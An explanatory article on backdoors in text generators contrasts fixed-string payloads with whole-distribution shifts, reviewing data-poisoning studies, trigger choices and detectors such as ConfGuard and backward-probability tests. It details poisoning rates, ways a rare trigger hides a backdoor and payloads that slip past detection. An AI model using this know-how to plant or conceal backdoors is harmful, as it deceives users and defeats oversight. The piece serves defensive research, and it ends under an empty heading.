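# Backdoors in text generators: forcing fixed words versus shifting the whole output distribution

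## Text generators, backdoors and the two ways to change an output

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, phrase, style or topic. The model works normally on other inputs, so everyday use gives people little reason to suspect anything. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where a small pattern of pixels could change the label the model gave to a picture. Text generators, which write summaries, translations, chat replies and computer code, give an attacker more options. The attacker can train the model to output a fixed string whenever the trigger appears, or can leave the wording to the model and change the probabilities of the words. With the second design, for instance, a summary of any article about a certain company could stay fluent and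 on topic but come out favourable. Much of what a defender can do depends on which design the attacker chose.

### From an input to a text

A text generator reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. For a given input the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of them all, which turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding rule then picks a token. It may take the likeliest one, draw one at random according to the probabilities, or carry several candidate texts forward and keep the best (beam search). The model runs again with the new token added, and so on until it produces a token that marks the end. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against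 Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, accordingly treat the probability of a whole output y, given an input x, as a product of conditional probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The output distribution is the full set of these probabilities, both for every possible next token and, by multiplying them, for every possible text. A backdoor changes the text by changing these probabilities. Sun and colleagues' malicious translation was four tokens long. To produce such a string reliably, the trigger has to push nearly all the probability onto the chosen token at each of four positions in a row. Making a summary more cheerful takes much smaller changes, spread over many positions.

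Perplexity, the usual measure for free-running text, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token. A low value means the text was predictable to that model. ROUGE scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one, measured in single words (ROUGE-1), word pairs (ROUGE-2) or the longest matching sequence (ROUGE-L). BLEU scores translations in a similar way, averaging the matches over runs of one to four words.

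### Trigger and payload

The payload is what the backdoor makes the model produce when a trigger activates it. For text generators, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists compliance with harmful requests, text with a steered sentiment, and code with exploitable flaws. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) separates explicit triggers, which are particular characters or sentences, from implicit triggers, which are features of style or syntax.

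Planting a backdoor means training one model for two jobs. Sun and colleagues' training objective is a weighted sum, which training makes as large as possible:

λ × (log-probability of normal outputs on clean inputs) + (1 − λ) × (log-probability of malicious outputs on triggered inputs)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two jobs. Because the two terms concern different inputs, a model can do well on both, so good behaviour on clean inputs is weak evidence that no backdoor exists. Some attackers can only secretly add examples to data that someone else will train on, while others train the model themselves and pass it on.

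### Why generation leaves room that classification does not

Most early work on backdoors in language models concerned classifiers, whose output is one label from a short list. Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023), in *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, note that one widely used set of film reviews has two labels and one set of news items has four. If a backdoor makes the model call a negative review positive, the label is wrong, and anyone who reads the review can see that.

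Two careful people will summarize the same article differently, and both may do it well. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, used this to build an attack in which a model can learn to favour, when the trigger is present, the acceptable outputs that best suit the attacker. The number of acceptable outputs matters more here than their length. Part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, produces a long output, but only one version is correct, so a backdoored tagger cannot differ from a clean one and still be right.

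Translation is less clear-cut. Sun and colleagues treat it as one-to-one in meaning, unlike dialogue, where replies to the same remark can have quite different meanings. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov count translation among the tasks with many valid outputs, though their attack reduced accuracy more in translation than in summarization.

One of their test articles was about Livingston, a former shale-mining town in Scotland. The clean model's summary described the town as home to some of the last miners' communities in the country. When the article contained the trigger, a model they had trained towards positive sentiment produced a summary about optimism for the town's future, and one trained towards negative sentiment produced a summary about disappointment at the lack of progress in mining. Both slanted summaries scored higher than the clean one on ROUGE-1 when compared with the human-written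 summary, at 37.3 for the positive model and 35.7 for the negative model against 32.1 for the clean model.

A triggered summary can serve the attacker and still be accurate, but a good ROUGE score does not establish that it is. ROUGE counts shared words, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that neither ROUGE nor BLEU measures truthfulness. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021), the first version of their paper, includes a summary in which the tyre maker Michelin agrees to buy a business "for an undisclosed sum". With the trigger in the same article, the same model gave the price as £1.5bn, so at least one of the two summaries is wrong.

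### Two designs and two tests for success

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov were already contrasting the two designs in that first version, of July 2021. They wrote that their method shifts "the entire output distribution" of a generator, unlike "point changes" such as inserting fixed positive words. They said earlier backdoors in generators had forced a predetermined sequence into the output regardless of context. Their method, model spinning, trains the generator against a second model that scores its output, and lets the generator choose among words that fit the context.

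The most practical way to tell the designs apart is by how the attacker would check for success. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define a function that returns 1 if an output satisfies the attacker and 0 if it does not. Every backdoor has such a function, but the designs differ in what is needed to compute it.

A string match is enough to tell whether a fixed-output backdoor worked, because the payload is a predetermined word or string. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the output contains the payload. *BadLingual* (2025), which covers backdoors triggered by the language of the input, uses a stricter exact-match score that requires the target statement to appear complete and accurate.

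The payload of an output-shifting backdoor is a property of the text, such as positive sentiment, that no list of strings can capture. The attacker therefore needs a second model, like a sentiment classifier, to detect it. Producing text with this property is the meta-task, while summarizing or translating is the main task, and a spun output is supposed to satisfy both.

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023), Yan, Yadav and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions, and needed a different test for each. When the backdoor slanted answers on a topic, they had ChatGPT rate each answer's sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. When it inserted a fixed line of code into Python programs, they searched the programs for that line.

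The clean Alpaca never produced the line of code, so every match after poisoning is due to the backdoor. But 82.0% of its answers about OpenAI were already positive, and poisoning for positive sentiment raised that to 97.0%, an effect of 15 percentage points. Sentiment scores also depend on the classifier. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiments on GPT-2, one classifier rated 48.3% of the clean model's texts as positive and another rated 39.6%, although both were trained on the same Yelp reviews. Yan and colleagues concede that they had no unified way to evaluate all their attacks, so their figures for code and sentiment cannot be used to rank the two payloads.

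Some payloads are close to the border between the two types. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), the target output is a normal answer joined to content the attacker specified. Most of that text varies with the question, but the attack succeeds if the added content appears, so the backdoor belongs with the fixed outputs. The payload in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) is response length, a property that countless different texts can share. This backdoor is therefore output-shifting, even though a token count can replace the second model.

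### One next word, changed in two ways

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose a summarizer has written "The company" and only five words can come next. An attacker who wants the company to look good scores "announced" and "celebrated" +1, "said" 0, and "warned" and "admitted" −1.

| Next word | Score | Clean model | Forced word | Shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| said | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.27 |
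| warned | −1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.11 |
| announced | +1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.37 |
| admitted | −1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.07 |
| celebrated | +1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 |
| **Entropy (nats)** | | 1.54 | 0 | 1.46 |
| **Divergence from clean (nats)** | | 0 | 2.30 | 0.16 |

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of −p × ln p over the words, in units called nats. It equals zero when one word is certain, and its maximum for five words is ln 5, or 1.61. The clean model's entropy of 1.54 is close to that maximum.

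Kullback–Leibler divergence, or divergence for short, measures how far a changed distribution q has moved from the clean distribution p. It is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over all words, which is the average of ln(q/p) for words drawn from the changed model.

A fixed-output backdoor puts all the probability on "celebrated". Entropy drops to 0, which defenders can look for, and the divergence is ln(1/0.10), or 2.30 nats.

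The shifted version multiplies each clean probability by exp(0.7 × score), then divides by the new total so that the results sum to one. The factor is about 2.01 for a favourable word, 1 for "said" and about 0.50 for an unfavourable word, and the total is 1.103. The probability of "announced", for example, rises from 0.20 to 0.20 × 2.01 / 1.103, or about 0.37. Because softmax takes exponentials, this is the same as adding 0.7 to the logits of favourable words and subtracting 0.7 from those of unfavourable ones.

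The favourable share rises from 0.30 to about 0.55 and the unfavourable share falls from 0.40 to 0.18. Yet entropy drops only from 1.54 to 1.46, and the divergence of 0.16 nats is about a fourteenth of the divergence caused by the forced word. The average score of the next word rises from −0.10 to +0.37, so over ten such choices the expected total rises from −1 to about +3.7. A sentiment classifier that reads the whole passage may well label it differently, even though the clean model might have written each of the words.

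The shifted distribution also still depends on context. Suppose the article reports a product recall and the clean model gives "warned" a probability of 0.90 and "announced" 0.10. The same multiplication lowers "warned" to 0.69, so it is still the most likely word, and any word that the clean model rules out stays at zero. A backdoor that forces a fixed word would output "celebrated" even here.

### Triggers and payloads are separate choices

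Neither design needs a particular kind of trigger. Sun and colleagues inserted the same few meaningless strings into the inputs of translation models and of a dialogue model. The poisoned translation data paired them with a single malicious output. The poisoned dialogue data paired them with 134,436 different ones, all real replies from film subtitles that contained a term from a hate-speech dictionary. (A dictionary is a cruder test than a sentiment model, but the wording was left to vary with the conversation.)

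Ordinary words can also trigger either payload. Chen and colleagues used a surname to trigger a fixed keyword or sentence, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used names to trigger positive summaries.

| | Fixed payload | Shifted payload |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare string as trigger** | A meaningless string makes a translation model output one set phrase (Sun and colleagues) | The same kind of string makes a dialogue model reply offensively, in varying words (Sun and colleagues) |
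| **Ordinary word or topic as trigger** | A surname makes a translation contain a set keyword (Chen and colleagues) | A name in an article makes its summary positive (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov) |

The trigger mostly determines which users the backdoor affects. A rare string activates the backdoor only when someone types it, so *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* considers it plausible, in some scenarios, that the user is an ally of the attacker. A name or a topic also appears in the inputs of people who don't know about the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov require this second kind of trigger because a slanted summarizer is useful to a propagandist only if it works on articles other people wrote.

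Studies often vary one of the two choices, and readers then credit the result to the other. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compares trigger tokens with trigger topics while keeping biased text as the payload. GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1, and the clean model scored 0.13. For negative bias with the plain form of the training data, the two token-triggered attacks averaged 0.21 and 0.22, while three topic-triggered attacks averaged 0.21, 0.29 and 0.37.

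This evidence is about triggers and does not show whether bias is easier to plant than a fixed string. Even as evidence about triggers, it is weaker than it appears. The attack that reached 0.37 was trained on answers from GPT-4, while the others were trained on answers from a weaker model. The trigger tokens also included everyday English words, and the prompts containing them were about the target topic too, so "token trigger" in this study does not mean "rare string".

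The benchmark *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combined five forms of trigger with several payloads on a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. Averaged over the five triggers, the attack succeeded in 84% of triggered cases when the payload was a fixed refusal message and in 33% when it was steered sentiment. Success at steering sentiment also varied with the trigger, from 65% for one nonsense word to 5% for a phrase giving the current year.

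One of the benchmark's five attacks is named after virtual prompt injection, a method by Yan and colleagues in which the backdoor responded to the subject of the question rather than to a fixed phrase. The benchmark's overview lists the attack's trigger as a topic, but in the experiments Li and colleagues put a fixed phrase in front of every instruction, whatever its subject. The attack's 14% on steered sentiment is therefore a result for a fixed phrase and does not show how well a topic trigger would have done.

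## Forcing fixed words into the output

An attacker can plant a fixed-output backdoor by writing one answer and attaching it to every training example that contains the trigger. Anyone who trains a model on those examples in the ordinary way may install the backdoor without knowing it.

### Training on one repeated answer

As with other backdoors, the training objective has one part for clean inputs and one for triggered inputs. In the version Wang, Zhang and colleagues give in *ConfGuard* (2025), every triggered input has the same answer. They write the objective as a loss to minimize, the negative log-probability of the training answers.

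A model minimizes cross-entropy loss by matching how often each answer occurs. If 30% of the replies to a greeting in the training data are "hello", the best probability for "hello" is 0.30. After the trigger, one answer occurs 100% of the time, so its best probability is 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the target token's logit is p − 1, where p is the token's probability. The derivative is −0.90 when p is 0.10 and −0.01 when p is 0.99, so it becomes small only when p is close to 1. The target also appears in training far more often than any single clean answer, which makes the model even more confident.

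The rest of a triggered input stops affecting the output because it does not help predict the fixed answer. One triggered example may be about football and another about banking, with only the trigger in common. The clean examples teach the model not to give that answer when the trigger is absent.

A failed experiment shows how literally a model learns these pairings. Chen and colleagues tried to hide their poisoning of an English-to-German translator by keeping the trigger and the target in separate examples. In some examples, the English sentence contained the trigger, a surname, and the German translation said "him". In others, the English sentence said "him" and the German translation contained a slur. The model learned to translate the surname as "him" and "him" as the slur, but it did not connect the surname to the slur. In this experiment at least, the attacker needed to put the trigger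 and the wrong answer in the same example, where someone inspecting the data could find them.

Longer targets are harder to produce in full, since the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of ten tokens has probability 0.99, the whole string has probability 0.90. At 0.90 per token, it drops to 0.35. The first token is probably the hardest, because the context still favours a normal answer at that point. Once the model has written the start of the target, those words become part of the context and make the rest easier to predict.

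### A word, a phrase or a whole sentence

Chen and colleagues tested targets of different lengths on translation and summarization. They assumed the attacker could alter a small number of training examples but could not control the model or its training. For the one-word attack, they put the surname in the input and replaced one word of the correct output with a slur, so most of each poisoned output was still right.

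| | English to German | English to Czech | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training examples** | 4.5 million | 1.0 million | 287,000 |
| **Success with 0.02% poisoned** | 90.3% (900 examples) | 81.4% (200) | 61.2% (57) |
| **Success with 0.1% poisoned** | 92.5% (4,500) | 88.7% (1,000) | 73.6% (287) |
| **Success with 0.2% poisoned** | 96.7% (9,000) | 93.6% (2,000) | 90.3% (574) |
| **Clean score lost at 0.2%** | 0.02 BLEU | 0.03 BLEU | 0.13 ROUGE-1 |

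The numbers of poisoned examples are approximate, calculated from the percentages. The clean German translator scored 28.01 BLEU and the clean summarizer 42.95 ROUGE-1, so nobody would notice losses this small in a routine quality check.

These results are for one type of translation model, a Transformer that Chen and colleagues trained from scratch. When they instead took a model already trained on clean data and briefly trained it on the poisoned set, the attack into German succeeded only 31.3% of the time with 0.02% of the set poisoned, and 76.5% with 0.2%. They suspected that the model had received too few updates to learn a new word pair.

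The standard translation test set contained only 91 suitable sentences, so Chen and colleagues also collected 1,000 tweets in which the surname occurred naturally. At the highest poisoning rate, the Transformer produced the slur for 93.8% of the tweets, close to its result on the standard test. A convolutional network, an older type of model, produced it for 89.4% of the standard test sentences and 75.6% of the tweets.

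A one-word target can be invisible to the reader. Chen and colleagues also used the end-of-text token as the target, so that the translation would stop where the surname occurred. With the surname at a random position, the German output averaged 11.8 words instead of the usual 23.3, and the model stopped at exactly the intended word in 31.0% of cases. This rose to 56.7% when the surname was the second word of the sentence, but the model never stopped at the right place when the surname was the first word.

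For phrases, Chen and colleagues give the example of an earlier attack by Wallace and co-authors (2021), which made a German-to-English translator output "hot coffee" instead of "iced coffee" and "fish burger" instead of "beef burger". Chen and colleagues criticize this attack because the attacker has to choose a target close in meaning to the original phrase. This restricts the attacker, but it also makes the error look like an ordinary mistranslation.

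Forcing a whole sentence was much harder. The target was a four-word fascist slogan in German, and at first the translator hardly ever produced it in full. Chen and colleagues then noticed that very short inputs containing the surname always produced the same sentence, though not the slogan. They took this as evidence that a single word could make the translator produce a whole sentence, so they added short inputs containing the trigger to the training data.

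With 0.2% of the data poisoned, the best of six versions of this attack produced the slogan in 99.5% of cases when the surname came first in the sentence. The success rate fell to 46.0% when the surname was at a random position and 28.5% when it was at the end. On the tweets, it was 53.3%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% success therefore holds for single words in many of the tests, but for a whole sentence only when the trigger comes first.

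The translator wrote only the slogan for short inputs, but for longer ones it often wrote the slogan and then translated the rest of the sentence. One tweet produced the slogan twice. Chen and colleagues counted these outputs as successes because they contained the slogan.

### One malicious translation, many offensive replies

Sun and colleagues had earlier poisoned translation and dialogue models at much higher rates, with a single malicious translation but many different offensive replies. They scored both attacks with BLEU, comparing the model's output on triggered inputs with the malicious text in the test set. These are their results when the trigger was a particular sentence structure:

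| Attack examples per clean example | Translation: attack BLEU | Translation: clean BLEU | Dialogue: attack BLEU | Dialogue: clean BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28.78 | 0 | 1.86 |
| 0.01 | 87.01 | 28.76 | 0.23 | 1.84 |
| 0.1 | 98.15 | 28.54 | 2.50 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 99.86 | 28.43 | 3.94 | 1.32 |

The translation figures come from a small English-German dataset. On a larger dataset, one attack example for every hundred clean ones was enough to reach an attack BLEU of 94.5 out of 100, which means the model reproduced the malicious string almost every time. Normal translations lost about 1% of their BLEU score even at the highest ratio of attack to clean examples.

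BLEU is the wrong measure for the dialogue attack, so the attack's low score of 3.94 doesn't establish that it failed or how often the model was offensive. Each triggered remark in the test set had one offensive reply as its reference, and a model could insult the user in completely different words and score close to zero. Even the clean model scored only 1.86 on normal conversation, because two sensible replies to the same remark may share very few words.

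The loss on clean inputs is easier to interpret, since BLEU had the same weakness before and after the poisoning. Dialogue quality on clean inputs fell by 29% at the highest poisoning ratio, probably because the model had to learn thousands of varied replies that overlap with ordinary conversation, rather than one fixed string. Sun and colleagues did not test a fixed reply in dialogue, so the task itself may also be responsible.

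### Scoring success when the output is free text

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines attack success rate as the share of triggered inputs that lead to the attacker's target output. This can be measured for a classifier by counting how often it outputs the target label, but for a text generator, evaluators must first decide how much of the target must appear and whether the surrounding text matters.

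*Turning Generative Models Degenerate* (Jiang, Kadhe et al., 2024) argues that overlap scores such as ROUGE can mislead even when the target is fixed. Suppose the attacker wants each summary to begin with a short claim that the news is fake, followed by the correct summary. A clean summary already shares most of its words with that target, so it scores high even though the attack failed. When a model completes an unfinished passage, a successful attack can score too low, because the model may finish the user's sentence before writing the target, and the extra words lower the score.

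Their alternative, Target Match, uses a list of distinctive phrases from the target:

Target Match = average over test inputs of (target phrases found in the output ÷ all target phrases)

If the list has four phrases and an output contains three, that output scores 0.75. Jiang and colleagues calculate this score separately on triggered inputs, where the attacker wants it to be high, and on clean inputs, where the attacker wants it near zero. The score on clean inputs shows whether the payload appears without the trigger, which a general quality score can miss.

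The experiments used T5-small, which has about 60 million parameters, for summarization and GPT-2 for text completion. The target text was a medical passage about the complications of a cancer treatment side effect, full of terms that did not occur in the datasets. Training used prefix-tuning, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small set of added numbers that act like extra tokens in front of the input.

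The number of added tokens made a large difference. With 5% of the examples poisoned and a sentence as the trigger, the summarizer of US Congressional bills scored about 20% on triggered inputs with 20 added tokens and close to 100% with more than 40. GPT-2 needed 80 added tokens to reach about 80% on Wikipedia text. So a fixed target is simple to specify, but a model with few adjustable parameters may not learn it.

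A single rare word worked much worse as a trigger than the sentence did. It had almost no success on the bills, and with more than 40 added tokens the summarizer scored above 10% on clean inputs. This means part of the medical passage appeared in summaries of bills that did not contain the trigger, which makes the backdoor much harder to hide.

Target Match gives partial credit, so its average can be ambiguous. An average of 80% could mean that four outputs in five contain every phrase, or that every output lacks a fifth of the phrases. The difference may not matter much for a slogan, but it does for a command, which usually won't run with a piece missing. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by counting an output as backdoored only if it contains the complete target.

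### Results on newer models

Chat models and agents (models that carry out actions on a computer) have made fixed payloads more dangerous. Wang and colleagues tested payloads that make a model recommend a link, or make an agent build a malicious website or download and run a malicious script. They planted these in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model, usually by poisoning 10% of the training data. To study backdoor removal, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses a simpler payload, a fixed four-word sentence in which the model gives its name as Bob or Alice.

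*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates for an agent backdoor on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. An attack counted as successful if the output contained keywords from the malicious payload. When half of the training examples were poisoned, every model produced the keywords in 100% of triggered cases. With 16.6% poisoned, success fell to zero on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model and to 15% on the instruction-tuned version. The Llama models were more susceptible.

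Percentages from different studies are hard to compare, even when they differ as much as the 16.6% that failed on a 2026 test and the 0.02% that was enough for a translator in 2023. One reason is that the absolute number of poisoned examples may matter more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters during their initial training, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

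That payload was a denial of service, measured by a rise in perplexity, so the figure of 250 does not carry over directly to fixed strings. Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with the idea. At the same rate of 0.02%, success was highest on the German data, which had 900 poisoned examples, and lowest on the news summaries, which had 57. But the tasks and models also differed, and no one varied the number of examples alone.

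### What the attacker gains

The main advantage of forcing fixed words is that the attacker can check for success with a string match, which takes almost no compute even for thousands of outputs. Training also needs no second model whose mistakes the generator could learn to exploit. The poisoned data are easy to produce because the attacker can copy the same answer into every example. An attacker who can only contribute data and never sees the model can still carry out the attack.

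Some payloads have to be fixed. A link with one wrong character may lead nowhere, or to a site the attacker doesn't control. A general preference for suspicious links would not make a model write one particular address, because each token of the address needs a probability close to 1. The same is true of a shell command. An agent runs the command whether or not it fits the conversation, so an attacker who targets agents loses little by ignoring the context.

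### What it costs, and why a rare trigger helps

Ignoring the context is a serious problem when a person reads the output, because the user can see that the model is failing at its main task, often without knowing anything about backdoors. For example, a user who asks for a summary of a bill might get a medical passage, and one who asks for a translation of a tweet about basketball might get a fascist slogan.

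The attacker's choice of words affects how obvious the failure is. A slur inside an otherwise correct translation leaves most of the text usable, and "hot coffee" for "iced coffee" would look like an ordinary mistake. For summarization, Chen and colleagues chose a sentence in which the model says it cannot summarize the text. A user who saw that once would probably blame a technical fault, but seeing it for every article that mentions the same person would be more suspicious.

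Repetition also helps an investigator. After seeing an unexplained link or command once, the investigator can search for that exact string in the model's other outputs and in its training data. If the string appears in many unrelated examples, the investigator can compare their inputs and may find the trigger. A single favourable summary of an article about a company gives the investigator no such string to search for, and a clean model could have written it.

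A rare trigger reduces these drawbacks by making it unlikely that anyone will see the fixed words even once. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example in which a short, odd phrase makes a model agree with a user's wrong answer. The model's ordinary behaviour does not reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it. This backdoor does not produce a fixed string, but a rare trigger would hide one in the same way.

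Suppose a backdoor's trigger occurs in one of every 10 million inputs. A tester who tries 100,000 ordinary inputs has about a 1% chance of encountering it. If the trigger is instead a name that occurs in one of every 1,000 inputs, the same tester should expect to encounter it about 100 times, and will probably notice the backdoor if its payload is fixed and conspicuous.

An attacker who uses a rare trigger must find a way to get it into the input. Wang and colleagues therefore associate rare triggers with attacks in which the attacker supplies the trigger, for instance to embarrass the company that runs the model or to make an agent do something harmful. Even with a rare trigger, the payload can leak onto clean inputs, as it did with the bill summarizer. In the agent experiments, lower poisoning rates reduced such leaks but also made the backdoor harder to plant.

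## How fixed outputs are detected

Training on one repeated answer pushes the probability of every payload token close to 1 when the trigger is present. A defender who can see the model's probabilities can look for long runs of tokens with probabilities this high. Such runs are rare in ordinary text, because every few words the model reaches a point where several continuations are plausible.

### A run of near-certain tokens

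Wang and colleagues call such a run a sequence lock and explain it by how often the model trains on each text. For a dataset of |D| examples, with a share λ of them poisoned and E passes (epochs) over the data, the model trains on the payload |D| × E × λ times. With 10,000 examples, 10% poisoned and 3 epochs, that is 3,000 times, against 3 times for each clean example. They compare this with work by Carlini and co-authors (2021), in which a language model was very likely to reproduce a text that had occurred 359 times in its training data.

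Their detector, ConfGuard, reads the probability of the likeliest next token at each step while the model is writing:

1. If the probability is above 0.99, ConfGuard adds one to a counter.
2. If it is 0.99 or lower, ConfGuard sets the counter back to zero.
3. If the counter exceeds 10, ConfGuard flags the output and stops the model.

In the version that Wang and colleagues published at AAAI, ConfGuard raises the alarm when a run reaches 10 tokens. In their tests, the model always wrote the most likely token, so ConfGuard read the probability of the token that appeared in the output. Because generation stops in the middle of the run, a long command may never be completed.

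A hypothetical example shows why the rule requires an unbroken run. Suppose that 60% of the tokens in a clean reply have a probability above 0.99, independently of one another. A 50-token reply then has about a 6% chance of containing 11 such tokens in a row. If the share rises to 80%, the chance is 61%. A payload whose tokens all have a probability of 0.999 always triggers the alarm if it is long enough.

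Wang and colleagues tested the rule on Llama-3.1-8B with a payload that downloads and runs a malicious script. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, SIQA (on social situations) and CQA (on common sense), and a set of chat conversations, UltraChat. Half of the test inputs contained a trigger, which was a rare word, a sentence structure or one of three writing styles. The table gives averages over these five triggers.

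| Method | SIQA: caught | SIQA: false positives | UltraChat: caught | UltraChat: false positives | CQA: caught | CQA: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perplexity** | 88.9% | 53.0% | 54.3% | 15.0% | 89.8% | 63.4% |
| **ONION** | 3.9% | 9.9% | 19.5% | 3.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **ConfGuard** | 99.4% | 1.65% | 99.3% | 5.3% | 97.0% | 7.8% |

The perplexity baseline flags a sentence if its perplexity under GPT-2 is more than three standard deviations above the average for a collection of clean sentences. Its high detection rates on the multiple-choice questions mean little, since it also flagged more than half of the clean inputs. On SIQA with a rare word as the trigger, for example, it flagged 99.2% of the triggered inputs and 97.5% of the clean ones.

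ONION, an older defence, removes any input word whose deletion greatly lowers the sentence's perplexity under GPT-2. If the model's answer then changes from malicious to harmless, the defender concludes that the word was a trigger. ONION performed poorly even on rare-word triggers, catching only 3.6% of them on SIQA and 2.7% on CQA. Wang and colleagues attribute its poor results to triggers made of grammar or style, which leave no odd word to remove, but this cannot fully explain the results because ONION also missed most rare words.

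ConfGuard ignores the input, so its detection depends much less on the form of the trigger. It caught at least 83% of the triggered outputs in each of 135 combinations of three models, three datasets, five triggers and three payloads. It needs no list of triggers and no reference model, whereas the defence CleanGen compares each token's probability with a second model's. ConfGuard added 0.02 seconds to an average response time of 5.42 seconds, while ONION doubled the response time.

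Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the count with perplexity, measured over a window of the same length. Detection stayed above 99% on all three datasets, but false positives rose to 5.2% on SIQA, 11.3% on UltraChat and 12.1% on CQA. Perplexity averages over the window, so several near-certain tokens can offset a doubtful one, whereas a single doubtful token ends the run under ConfGuard's rule.

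### False alarms and memorized text

The UltraChat figure is probably the best guide to false alarms in ordinary use. In the multiple-choice sets, the models learned to answer clean questions with "The answer is" followed by an option, and many such answers are shorter than 11 tokens.

A false-positive rate of 5.3% also means that most alarms are false when triggers are uncommon. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 chats contain the trigger. At the UltraChat rates, ConfGuard would catch 99 of those 100 but would also flag about 5,300 clean replies, so only about one alarm in 54 would be genuine. The defender could then group the flagged passages by their exact wording. A fixed payload would appear 99 times in the same words, but a stock refusal or a legal disclaimer might too.

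Memorized text can cause false alarms, because a model can also recite a famous speech or a software licence with near certainty. The false-positive rate for Qwen2.5-7B on CQA averaged 18.6%, and Wang and colleagues suspected this was because the model had already seen the questions, or similar ones, before they fine-tuned it.

Their own check only weakly supports the idea. They ran ConfGuard on 2,000 clean examples from each of Llama's fine-tuning sets, and the average false-positive rate was below 3% on SIQA and about 5% on UltraChat. On CQA it ranged from 2% to 9% depending on the payload, and one combination of trigger and payload reached 32%. Seeing an example two to five times during fine-tuning evidently does not make a model recite it. The check does not cover texts that occur hundreds of times in a model's original training data, which are more likely to be a problem.

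The false-positive rate also depended on which backdoor the model contained. For the DeepSeek chat model on SIQA, it was 1.0% with one combination of trigger and payload and 47.3% with another. A defender who sets the thresholds on one model therefore cannot assume the same false-positive rate on another.

### Payloads that ConfGuard would miss

ConfGuard only detects long payloads. Chen and colleagues' one-word slur and Sun and colleagues' four-token translation are too short to produce a run of 11 tokens. The best run length also varied in Wang and colleagues' tests, from about 9 tokens on CQA to about 14 on the other two datasets, so a defender who doesn't know the payload has to guess which length to use.

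The payload must also have appeared often enough in training. On CQA, detection was weak at low poisoning rates and approached 100% only when about 15% of the examples were poisoned. Wang and colleagues think that a small number of poisoned examples does not create a strong lock. By their formula, with 10% of examples poisoned, the payload appeared about 1,900 times in training on CQA, 4,000 times on UltraChat and 10,000 times on SIQA. ConfGuard's detection rate was lowest on CQA, which fits their explanation, but the datasets differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

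The evidence is also limited because Wang and colleagues counted only outputs that reproduced the whole target, leaving out those that broke off or departed from it halfway. Presumably, the model was less certain in those cases and ConfGuard was more likely to miss them.

An output-shifting backdoor could not pass this count either, because it has no target sentence. Wang and colleagues suggest that users could run ConfGuard to protect themselves against propaganda triggered by a politician's name, but every payload they tested was a fixed string, so their detection rates don't show whether it would catch slanted summaries or answers. In the five-word example given earlier, the most likely word after the shift had a probability of 0.37, which would reset ConfGuard's counter to zero.

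### Working backwards from the output

Sun and colleagues used a method that does not depend on the length of the payload. They computed the backward probability, the probability of the input given the output. For translation, this amounts to checking how likely the original sentence is as a translation of the output. A correct German translation of an English sentence about a train strike makes that sentence fairly probable, but a fixed malicious phrase does not, because the model would have produced it whatever the sentence was about.

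By Bayes' rule, the backward probability of an input x given an output y is

p(x | y) = p(y | x) × p(x) / p(y)

so it exceeds the input's ordinary probability p(x) only if the output is likelier after this input than it is in general. After the trigger, a fixed output is equally likely for every input. It reveals that the trigger was there and nothing else about the sentence.

The backward test is especially useful for dialogue, where a defender has no single correct reply to compare against. "At six" and "ask your sister" are both good answers to a question about when dinner is, and they share no words, but either one makes a question of that sort more probable. Sun and colleagues report that the test worked against all the types of attack they tried, in both dialogue and translation.

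Even a reverse model trained on the poisoned data should give a low score. If 1,000 unrelated inputs all had the same output, the reverse model can learn that the trigger goes with that output, but it cannot identify which of the 1,000 inputs led to it.

Bland replies are likely to cause false alarms. "I don't know" fits nearly any question, so it reveals as little about the question as a payload does. The signal also weakens if the model still performs part of its task. When Chen and colleagues' translator followed the slogan with a real translation, translating the output back would have recovered much of the original. A favourable summary is harder still to detect this way, because it keeps the article's names, places and events, so the article is about as probable given that summary as it is given a neutral one.

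### Searching a model for its target

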